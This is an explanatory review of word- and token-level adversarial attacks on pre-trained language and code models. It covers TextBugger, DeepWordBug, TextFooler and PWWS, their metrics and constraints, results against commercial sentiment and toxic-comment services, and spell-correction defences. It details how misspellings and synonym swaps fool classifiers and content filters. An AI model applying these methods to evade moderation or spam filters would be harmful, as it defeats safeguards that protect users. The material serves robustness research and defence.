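# Word-level and token-level adversarial attacks on pre-trained language and code models

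## What a word-level attack is and how its success is measured

A word-level adversarial attack changes a few words of a text until a trained language model gives a wrong answer, although a person reading the altered text would still give the right one. The altered text is called an adversarial example. The same method works on source code, where the attacker changes variable names or other symbols. An attack that changes the word fragments modern models take as input is usually called a token-level attack. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for running such attacks, gives a typical case. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. It rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

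Researchers run these attacks mainly to find out how often a model that scores well on ordinary inputs fails after small changes that should not matter. The best-known attacks date from 2018 to 2023, and newer models have replaced the ones they targeted.

### The models and their tasks

Most of the targets are pre-trained models, and the standard example is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the network processed about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and learned to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of them hidden, from the context on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. In fine-tuning, the researchers added one output layer and trained the whole network further on labelled examples of a single task, which took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors. The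 smaller of BERT's two versions has 110 million parameters.

CodeBERT is a counterpart to BERT for programs. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) pre-trained the 125-million-parameter model on GitHub functions in six programming languages, about 2.1 million with written descriptions and 6.4 million without. It learned to predict hidden tokens and to detect tokens that a simpler model had swapped in. Fine-tuning works much as it does for BERT.

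A token may be a whole word, but it is often only a piece of one. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, far fewer than English has words, so BERT splits rarer words into pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) describes one widely used way to choose the pieces, byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merges produce "low" and the ending "er". The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, then splits into "low" and "er". An attacker who swaps a common word for a rare synonym may therefore replace one token with several, and a long variable name in a program can also span several tokens.

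The same few tasks recur in this literature. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used the text datasets below, among others, to test its attack, TextFooler. The code datasets come from *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark collection.

| Task | What the model must decide or produce | Common dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive or negative | IMDB (film reviews, 215 words on average); MR (single sentences, 20 words) |
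| Topic | Which of four news topics an article belongs to | AG News (43 words) |
| Entailment | Whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither | SNLI (570,000 sentence pairs) |
| Defect detection | Whether a function has a flaw that an attacker could exploit | Devign (27,318 C functions from two open-source projects) |
| Clone detection | Whether two pieces of code do the same thing | BigCloneBench (about 900,000 Java training pairs) |
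| Code translation | The C# version of a Java method, or the reverse | 11,800 matched pairs |
| Code summarization | An English comment for a function | CodeSearchNet (about 908,000 training examples) |

The first five tasks produce a label, so an attack either changes the label or fails. Translation and summarization produce code or text whose quality varies by degree, so attacks on them need graded measures of success.

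### Why image attacks do not carry over

Adversarial examples became well known through images. The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) takes one line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel's value raises the error. The attacker changes every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, and the small increases in error add up. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a model classifies a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change that no viewer would notice.

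This depends on two properties of images that text lacks. Pixel values are continuous, so a small step in any direction gives another image, and the distance between two images is easy to compute. Words are discrete, and the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input for minimizing that distance. Counting edits does not settle how to measure distance, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence at an edit distance of one, as Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues note in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021).

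Following the gradient in a word's embedding, the list of continuous numbers into which a network first converts the word, does not reliably get round the second problem. The step usually ends at a point between words, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) concludes that gradient attacks do not apply directly because an altered embedding need not correspond to any valid word. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add another objection. An image attack can shift all the pixels at once because nobody sees the shift, but readers can see every changed word, and a sentence with every word replaced by a near neighbour looks odd to them. A text attack can instead aim for a change that readers see but consider irrelevant.

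Attackers can still use gradients, but the method is more complex. Guo and colleagues optimized a table of probabilities, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary, instead of searching for a single altered sentence. At each position, the model receives an average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. This average is continuous, so gradient descent works. The attacker then samples sentences from the optimized table until one fools the model. This attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News to 2.5%.

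That attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data, and can only send inputs and read the outputs. Those outputs normally include confidence scores, which most of the well-known word-level attacks depend on. Some services return only a label, which makes the attack harder. The attacker can then build adversarial examples on their own model and hope that they transfer to the target.

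### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 there were many attacks, each with its own code, and it was hard to see how they differed. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 of them in TextAttack from four types of interchangeable parts.

The *goal function* defines success. For a classifier, the goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a translation model, the goal might be an output that shares no word with the original translation.

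The *transformation* generates candidate changes. Substitution is by far the most common, with replacements taken from a thesaurus, a table of similar words or a masked language model. Others insert or delete words, or insert, delete or swap characters inside a word.

*Constraints* rule out candidates. An attacker may cap the share of words changed, require that nouns be replaced only with nouns, run a grammar checker, or set a minimum similarity between the original text and the new one. Most attacks in the library also leave function words such as "the" unchanged and never change the same word twice.

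The *search method* determines which candidates to try and in what order. It is needed because a sentence of 20 words with 50 candidate synonyms for each has $51^{20}$ versions, or roughly $10^{34}$. The usual shortcut is greedy search with word importance ranking, which scores each word once, then goes through the words from most to least important, keeping the best replacement for each. For the same sentence, that takes at most 1,021 calls to the model: one for the original, 20 for the scores and 1,000 for the candidates. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the better ones and alters them again. This explores more combinations but needs far more queries.

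Given a text $x$, an attack on a model $F$ searches for an altered text $x_{adv}$ that meets the goal $G(F, x_{adv})$ and every constraint $C_i(x, x_{adv})$.

### A six-word example

Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "The acting was truly superb throughout" and rates it positive with a confidence of 0.94. The sentence and all the numbers here are invented, but the procedure is the standard greedy one. The importance score of word $w_i$ is the fall in confidence in the correct label $Y$ after the attacker deletes that word:

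$$I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)$$

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.93 | 0.01 | function word, skipped |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.04 | 4 |
| was | 0.93 | 0.01 | function word, skipped |
| truly | 0.82 | 0.12 | 2 |
| superb | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1 |
| throughout | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3 |

The attacker starts with "superb" and tries two candidates from a list of similar words. "Splendid" lowers the confidence in "positive" to 0.63, so the label doesn't change. "Terrific" lowers it to 0.41. Since there are only two labels, the classifier now predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.59, and the attack ends. If both candidates had failed, the attacker would have kept whichever lowered the confidence more and moved on to "truly". The attack took nine queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and two for the substitutes.

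A black-box attacker can follow this procedure without knowing why "terrific" lowers the score. The training reviews may have contained the word mostly in complaints, or its embedding may lie close to that of "terrible".

### How attacks judge whether meaning survives

In the example, the two substitutes came from "a list of similar words", and a real attack would also have compared the new sentence with the old one. Attack software finds substitutes and compares sentences automatically, and the later attacks mostly use the same three resources.

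The first is a set of word embeddings known as counter-fitted. Ordinary embeddings come from patterns of co-occurrence: words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms appear in similar contexts too. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, show that in GloVe, a popular set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attacker who used those as synonyms would simply reverse the review. Counter-fitting adjusts the finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms $S$ and antonyms $A$. With the distance $d$ defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, it minimizes the sum of three terms:

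$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max(0,\ 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(v'_u, v'_w) \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \max(0,\ d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j))$$

The first term pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles. The second pulls synonyms together. The third penalizes any word that drifts away from its original neighbours $N(i)$, to preserve what the vectors had already captured about other words. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and a run took under two minutes on a laptop. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked for similarity, the rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The last of these is not a synonym of "expensive"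 or even an adjective, which is one reason some attacks add a part-of-speech check.

WordNet, the second resource, is a dictionary database that George Miller began at Princeton in the 1980s. The current edition groups words into about 120,000 sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". People compiled the entries, so its synonyms do share at least one sense, but it may not be the sense used in the text under attack. For example, "bright" appears in one set with "shining" and in another with "clever", and a program that looks up the word without its context can pick either.

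Both of these work on single words. The third resource, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares whole sentences. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, released two networks that turn an English text into a vector of 512 numbers, one more accurate and the other faster. The training material was Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, plus the labelled SNLI pairs. The similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ depends on the angle between them:

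$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.5. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for the more accurate network and 0.72 for the faster one. An attacker accepts a candidate text if its score stays above a threshold. Many attacks use the plain cosine instead of this formula, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it applies to. Human judges have often found that texts that pass the threshold no longer mean the same as the originals.

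### The metrics

Take a test set of $N$ texts, of which the model classifies $C$ correctly before the attack. The attacker works on those $C$ texts and flips $S$ of them. Then:

$$\text{original accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} \qquad \text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{C-S}{N} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{C}$$

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 720 of them, the original accuracy is 90%, the after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%, and the attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. After-attack accuracy equals original accuracy times one minus the success rate, so when a paper reports only two of these figures, the reader can calculate the third. For example, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on the MR sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of 86.6%.

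The success rate depends on which texts are counted. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had first classified correctly, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks, and this is now normal practice. In the example, dividing the number of successful attacks by all 1,000 texts would give 72%. Also counting the 100 texts that the model had already misclassified as successes would give 82%.

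Two more figures describe what a success cost. The perturbation rate is the share of words changed, and the query count is the number of calls to the model, each averaged over texts:

$$\text{perturbation rate} = \text{mean of } \frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{words in the text}} \qquad \text{query count} = \text{mean number of model calls per text}$$

In the six-word review these are 1/6, or 17%, and 9. Perturbation rates depend heavily on length. One changed word is 17% of that review but less than half a percent of an average IMDB review. Length also affects success. Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but on only 70% of SNLI pairs, where they could change only the second sentence, which averages nine words. They attributed the difference to the shorter text.

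### Why success rates are hard to compare

A looser constraint lets more candidates through, and more candidates mean more successes. The published attacks set their constraints very differently. These are the settings in TextAttack's versions of five of them:

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Cap on words changed | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 20% | word distance; language model must find the word plausible |
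| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none beyond the synonym list |
| TextBugger | character edits; 5 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | none | sentence similarity of at least 0.8 (angular) |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | none | word cosine of at least 0.5; same part of speech; sentence similarity of at least 0.84 (angular) |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from a masked language model | 40% | sentence cosine of at least 0.2 |

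The last two rows differ more than they appear to. TextFooler's threshold of 0.84 on the angular scale corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between the two sentence vectors, or a cosine of 0.88. BERT-Attack's cosine threshold of 0.2 allows an angle of up to 78 degrees, which excludes very little. TextFooler also compares only a 15-word window and skips the check for shorter texts.

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, which uses greedy search, than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. The two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods, so this comparison could not show that greedy search was better. To measure the effect of the constraints, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both search methods against the same BERT classifier on 1,000 MR texts,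 first under TextFooler's constraints and then under stricter ones tuned to human judgments of meaning.

| Constraints | Search | Attack success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Stricter | genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search moved it by four at most. The genetic search had a slightly higher success rate than greedy search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from its looser constraints. However, the genetic search needed about 40 times as many queries as greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and about 160 times as many under the stricter ones.

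## The TextBugger attack on commercial text classifiers

TextBugger misspells or replaces a few words of a document to change how a classifier labels it. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) ran it against text-analysis services that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller companies then offered online. Most of its changes affect single letters, so it is a borderline word-level attack. But it picks its targets word by word, and researchers still use it to test newer models.

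The attack it had to beat was DeepWordBug, from January of the same year. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, score each word $x_i$ by how much it changes the classifier's output $F$ when it follows the text before it, plus how much it changes the output when it precedes the text after it, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second part:

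$$\mathrm{score}(x_i) = \big[F(x_1 \ldots x_i) - F(x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\big] + \lambda\,\big[F(x_i \ldots x_n) - F(x_{i+1} \ldots x_n)\big]$$

DeepWordBug then makes one random edit to each of the top-scoring words. It swaps two adjacent letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so "Team" might become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". On AG News this cut the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, from 90.5% to 24.8%. However, the attack was allowed 30 letter edits per article, and it uses all of them without checking whether the label has already changed. The articles average 41 words, so it misspelled about three-quarters of a typical article.

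### How TextBugger works

The black-box version first splits the document into sentences, sends each one to the classifier alone, and discards those whose label differs from the document's. It then sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few express the opinion, so an attacker who starts with those few should need fewer queries.

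Within the top sentence, the attack ranks words by deletion, with the same importance score as in the six-word example above. It then takes the most important word and generates five kinds of altered version:

| Change | Rule | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | a space inside the word, only in words under six letters | f oolish |
| Delete | a random letter, but never the first or last | folish |
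| Swap | two adjacent letters, but never the first or last | fooilsh |
| Lookalike | a similar-looking character, or a neighbour on the keyboard | fo0lish |
| Replace | one of the five nearest words in the GloVe embeddings | silly |

(The paper's own example for the first row breaks the six-letter rule, which is there because a space can split a long word into two real ones.)

The attack tries these versions on the classifier and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. If the label changes, the attack stops. If the cosine similarity between the Universal Sentence Encoder vectors of the new and original documents has fallen to 0.8 or below, the attack ends in failure. Otherwise it moves on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

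Li and colleagues chose GloVe for the last row because word2vec, another set of embeddings, puts "better" next to "worst". GloVe has the same fault, although they considered its neighbours safe. Mrkšić and colleagues had already shown that it puts "expensive" close to "cheaper". Other replacements are trivial, such as "No" for "no" in one successful attack.

The white-box version skips the sentence ranking and the deletions. It computes the importance of a word from the gradient, that is, from how fast the confidence $F_y$ in the correct label changes as the word's vector changes:

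$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

From there on it generates and selects the changes in the same way.

### Why a misspelling works

Many classifiers of that period looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. Gao and colleagues point out that these dictionaries often hold no more than 50,000 words, while there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, so a random edit almost never produces another word in the dictionary. The classifier therefore treats the edited word as unknown, although people can still read it with little effort. Gao and colleagues cite a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed reading by about 11%.

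The "unknown" vector can also bias a classifier towards one label. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in a collection of Enron emails were in spam. Misspelling a word in an ordinary email therefore both hides the word and pushes a spam filter towards labelling the email as spam.

BERT can represent words outside its vocabulary by splitting them into pieces, but a misspelling can change the pieces completely. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) show "inspird" breaking into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which is related to inspiring. They found that a single typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the word with the smallest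 gradient lowered it only to 91.7%. Inserted letters did the least damage, since a word such as "applee" can keep most of its original pieces.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that misspellings hurt BERT more than a dictionary-based network, even though BERT splits words into pieces and some of a misspelled word usually survives. They searched all the one-letter edits their rules allowed in a sentence for one that changed the label. This lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% for the dictionary-based network and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT. Their explanation is that nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" gives the dictionary-based network the same input, so the attacker has little choice, while each misspelling gives BERT a different input and the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

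### Results on sentiment services

Li and colleagues first attacked three sentiment classifiers they had trained themselves. Against an LSTM with 90.7% accuracy on IMDB reviews, the white-box attack succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9% of the words. An adaptation of the one-line image attack, which moves each word's vector along the gradient and substitutes the nearest real word, succeeded 31.5% of the time. Changing randomly chosen words almost never worked.

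The black-box tests covered ten targets: nine online services and fastText, a classifier that Facebook offered for download. These are the IMDB results for six of them:

| Target | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
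| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

In an average IMDB review, 1.2% is two or three words. In one example, a space inside "weak" and lookalike characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" changed Amazon's classification from 100% negative to 89% positive. Microsoft's and IBM's services were among the easiest to fool, even though they were the most accurate of the ten. On the shorter MR texts, the attack's success rate ranged from 65.5% against fastText to 98.8% against IBM. The shares of changed words are less certain than the success rates, because the paper gives 4.2% in its table and 7% in its text for Microsoft on MR.

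TextBugger was also faster than DeepWordBug, taking 4.6 seconds per review against Amazon compared with 44. Li and colleagues point out that DeepWordBug has to change more words to succeed because it chooses edits at random, while TextBugger compares several and keeps the best. The comparison isn't quite even, though. The tables list DeepWordBug as changing 10% of the words for every target, which looks like a fixed setting, whereas TextBugger could continue until it succeeded or reached the similarity limit.

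TextBugger rarely replaced a whole word. It most often inserted spaces against Amazon and Microsoft, and substituted lookalike characters against IBM and fastText. These results therefore provide evidence mainly about misspellings, and little about synonyms.

TextBugger also fooled most of the toxic-comment detectors that Li and colleagues tried, though generally less often than the sentiment services. Texts altered to fool the researchers' own classifiers worked less well against the commercial sentiment services, with success rates between about 15% and 40%. Such texts could still be useful to an attacker when a service limits the number of queries.

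### What readers noticed

To check that people could still read the altered texts, Li and colleagues showed 500 originals and 500 successful adversarial texts to 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers judged whether each text was positive or negative, or toxic or not, and correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Pruthi and colleagues found much the same in a smaller test of one-letter attacks, where people correctly identified the sentiment of 49 of 50 unaltered reviews and 48 of 50 altered ones.

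The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They spotted 30.1% of the changes TextBugger made and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice and replaced words the hardest. Almost all the lookalike characters they spotted were zeros replacing the letter "o", and they seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l".

This is good evidence that the attack did not change the correct label, but weaker evidence that it preserved the meaning, because a reader can tell that a 200-word review is negative even if one of its sentences no longer makes sense.

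### TextBugger against BERT

Li and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned BERT among the target models they trained themselves. Google had released BERT only two months before their paper appeared. The commercial results apply to the services as they were in 2018, and the companies told them that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

The evidence on BERT-type models comes from later studies, which can run the attack from the TextAttack library. Unlike the original, the library's code does not rank sentences and instead ranks all the words of the text at once. This makes little difference for a single sentence but requires many more queries for a long review. The code also does not change function words, which Li and colleagues deliberately kept as targets because they affected predictions. In the settings of Morris and colleagues listed earlier, replacement words come from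 counter-fitted embeddings instead of GloVe, and the angular threshold of 0.8 is almost the same as the original cosine threshold.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, ran this version against a fine-tuned BERT on the full test sets of several tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
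| Whether a sentence is subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 97.4% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST2) | 92.1% | 30.4% | 67.0% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 84.4% | 3.3% | 96.2% |

The same attack on the same kind of model succeeds on between a third of the texts and nearly all of them. One plausible reason is that a single strange word can make two sentences look different in content, while many words in a sentence are clues to whether it is subjective.

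DeepWordBug also works on BERT. Morris and colleagues report that it succeeded on 80.9% of IMDB reviews and 99.0% of SNLI pairs. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 60.5% success rate for DeepWordBug against BERT on AG News, compared with 50.9% for TextBugger. TextBugger had the higher success rate in Li and colleagues' tables. The order probably reversed because TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug limits only the number of letter edits and does not check sentence similarity. Its altered texts had an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, compared with 0.90 for TextBugger's.

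Both figures understate how vulnerable BERT is to misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own attack, Charmer, finds the positions where changing a character matters most, rather than ranking words. It tries every character there, keeps the best and repeats. It succeeded on 98.5% of the AG News texts with an average of 3.7 character edits, against 19.8 for TextBugger. Misspellings may even be a bigger problem for BERT than missing words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, describes a 2019 study in which misspellings did significantly more harm than adding or removing whole words.

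### Spelling correction

Li and colleagues tested two defences against TextBugger, adversarial training and spelling correction. For the second, they ran the altered texts through a context-aware Microsoft spell checker before classification. On IMDB reviews, this cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon, from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft and from 70.1% to 22.2% against Google. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, fell further, to 9.8% against Amazon.

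The spell checker undid fewer than 10% of the word replacements, since the substitutes are real words. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who expects a spell checker could use more of these replacements. Heavier misspelling also makes spell checking less effective. In Gao and colleagues' test on AG News, an autocorrector raised an attacked LSTM's accuracy from 12.3% to 82.1% when the attack had inserted one letter per word, but only from 14.3% to 33.7% when it had deleted two letters per word.

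A stricter test lets the attacker query the classifier and the corrector together. Pruthi and colleagues did this with a small network that predicts each intended word from its first letter, its last letter, the unordered letters in between and the surrounding words. When it can't identify a word, it substitutes a neutral one such as "a". With this network correcting its input, BERT kept 75.0% accuracy under the one-letter attack, compared with 45.8% without it and 67.0% with an ordinary spell checker. A variant that used a second network with a larger vocabulary for difficult words made fewer recognition errors (6.9% instead of 10.6%), but BERT's accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.0%. The variant produced more distinct outputs for different misspellings, which again gave the attacker more options.

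Pruthi and colleagues allowed the attacker to edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that such limits are unrealistic and that defences of this kind depend on them. For example, some of these limits forbid adding or removing a space, but adding a space is one of TextBugger's five basic changes. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted one restriction, the attack's success rate against a defended model rose from 0.96% to as much as 98.09%.

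## The PWWS attack with dictionary synonyms

A spell checker removes most of TextBugger's changes but leaves correctly spelled words alone. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) therefore replaces whole words with synonyms from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues presented it in July 2019 in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, together with a new rule for deciding which words to replace first.

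### Choosing a substitute for each word

For each word $w_i$ in a text $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack looks up the set of WordNet synonyms $L_i$. It tries each synonym in the original text, with every other word unchanged, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in $y$:

$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w' \in L_i}\big[P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x'_i)\big] \qquad \Delta P_i^* = P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x_i^*)$$

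Here $x'_i$ is the text with the candidate $w'$ in position $i$, and $x_i^*$ is the text with the winning candidate there.

This doesn't work well for names, because WordNet has roughly 155,000 words but very few named entities, as *Mapping PPDB to WordNet* points out. PWWS therefore adds one candidate for each named entity, a category that here includes numbers. The candidate is the most frequent entity of the same type among those that do not appear in texts of the correct class. In negative film reviews, for example, the attack replaced numbers with 7, the most common number in positive reviews. (Negative reviews mention 7 too, so the experiments must have applied the definition loosely.)

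The attacker needs a labelled collection of similar texts to find these entities, and ordinary black-box access does not provide one. TextAttack leaves out the entity rule for this reason, so later results from that library cover only synonym substitution.

### Deciding the order

The saliency of a word is the fall in confidence when the attacker replaces it with an "unknown" token. It is the importance score from the six-word example, except that the word is hidden instead of deleted:

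$$S_i = P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid \hat{x}_i)$$

PWWS converts the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and multiplies each weight by the confidence drop from the best substitute:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

PWWS then replaces words in descending order of $H_i$, using the substitutes it has already chosen, until the label changes. It does not retest the candidates after each replacement, even though an earlier replacement may have made a different synonym the better choice.

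Take the three-word review "Wonderful little film". The numbers are invented, but WordNet does list all three substitutes.

| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best substitute | Confidence drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful | 0.4 | 0.415 | marvelous | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| little | 0.1 | 0.307 | petty | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.278 | flick | 0.05 | 0.014 |

PWWS replaces "little" first, although "Wonderful" is four times as salient. If the attack had multiplied the drops by the saliencies themselves, the scores would have been 0.04, 0.02 and 0, and "Wonderful" would have come first.

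The softmax makes this difference because it gives similar weights to saliencies this small. The saliencies in the example differ by at most 0.4, so the largest weight is only $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times the smallest, while the largest confidence drop is four times the smallest. In a long review, most saliencies are close to zero, so the order depends almost entirely on the confidence drop.

### Results against four baselines

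Ren and colleagues attacked four small networks that they had trained from scratch, although the pre-trained model BERT had been available for nine months. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), one that detects patterns in groups of three adjacent words and one that takes individual characters as input. The other two were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

The four baseline attacks also use WordNet synonyms:

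- Random replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms.
- Gradient estimates the effect of each synonym from the network's gradient.
- Text order picks the best synonym for each word, as PWWS does, but goes through the text from start to finish.
- Saliency also picks the best synonym for each word, but ranks the words by saliency alone.

The table shows each network's accuracy before and after the attacks. The last column is the share of words that PWWS replaced.

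| Target | Before | PWWS | Saliency | Text order | Gradient | Random | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% | 3.38% |
| AG News, character CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% | 18.93% |
| AG News, word CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% | 16.76% |
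| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% | 25.43% |

PWWS reduced accuracy the most on all six targets, but most of its advantage over random replacement comes from testing the synonyms and keeping the best. On IMDB, doing this in text order lowered the word CNN's accuracy from 45.36% under random replacement to 10.00%, and switching to the PWWS order lowered it further to 5.50%. The PWWS order also reduced the share of words replaced from 15.06% to 3.81%. Against the LSTM on the same reviews, it reduced that share only from 4.34% to 3.38%.

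Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested the ordering rule separately, with the same synonyms and the same constraints for every search method. These are their results for WordNet substitutes against an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews:

| Search method | Attack success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 74.6% | 98 |
| Saliency order | 75.8% | 204 |
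| PWWS order | 77.8% | 361 |
| Full greedy search, which reconsiders every word at each step | 80.0% | 982 |

PWWS needs more queries than the saliency order because it must test every synonym of every word before ranking any of them. In 8 of 15 experiments, it used more queries than even full greedy search, which also succeeded slightly more often on average. Yoo and colleagues therefore question whether PWWS is useful.

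The order in which words are replaced matters more when each word has more substitutes. HowNet, a dictionary that labels each word with basic units of meaning, offers about four times as many substitutes per word as WordNet. With HowNet substitutes, attacks on an LSTM succeeded on 86.2% of film-review sentences using the PWWS order and 68.0% using a random order. With WordNet substitutes, the figures were 73.4% and 71.8%.

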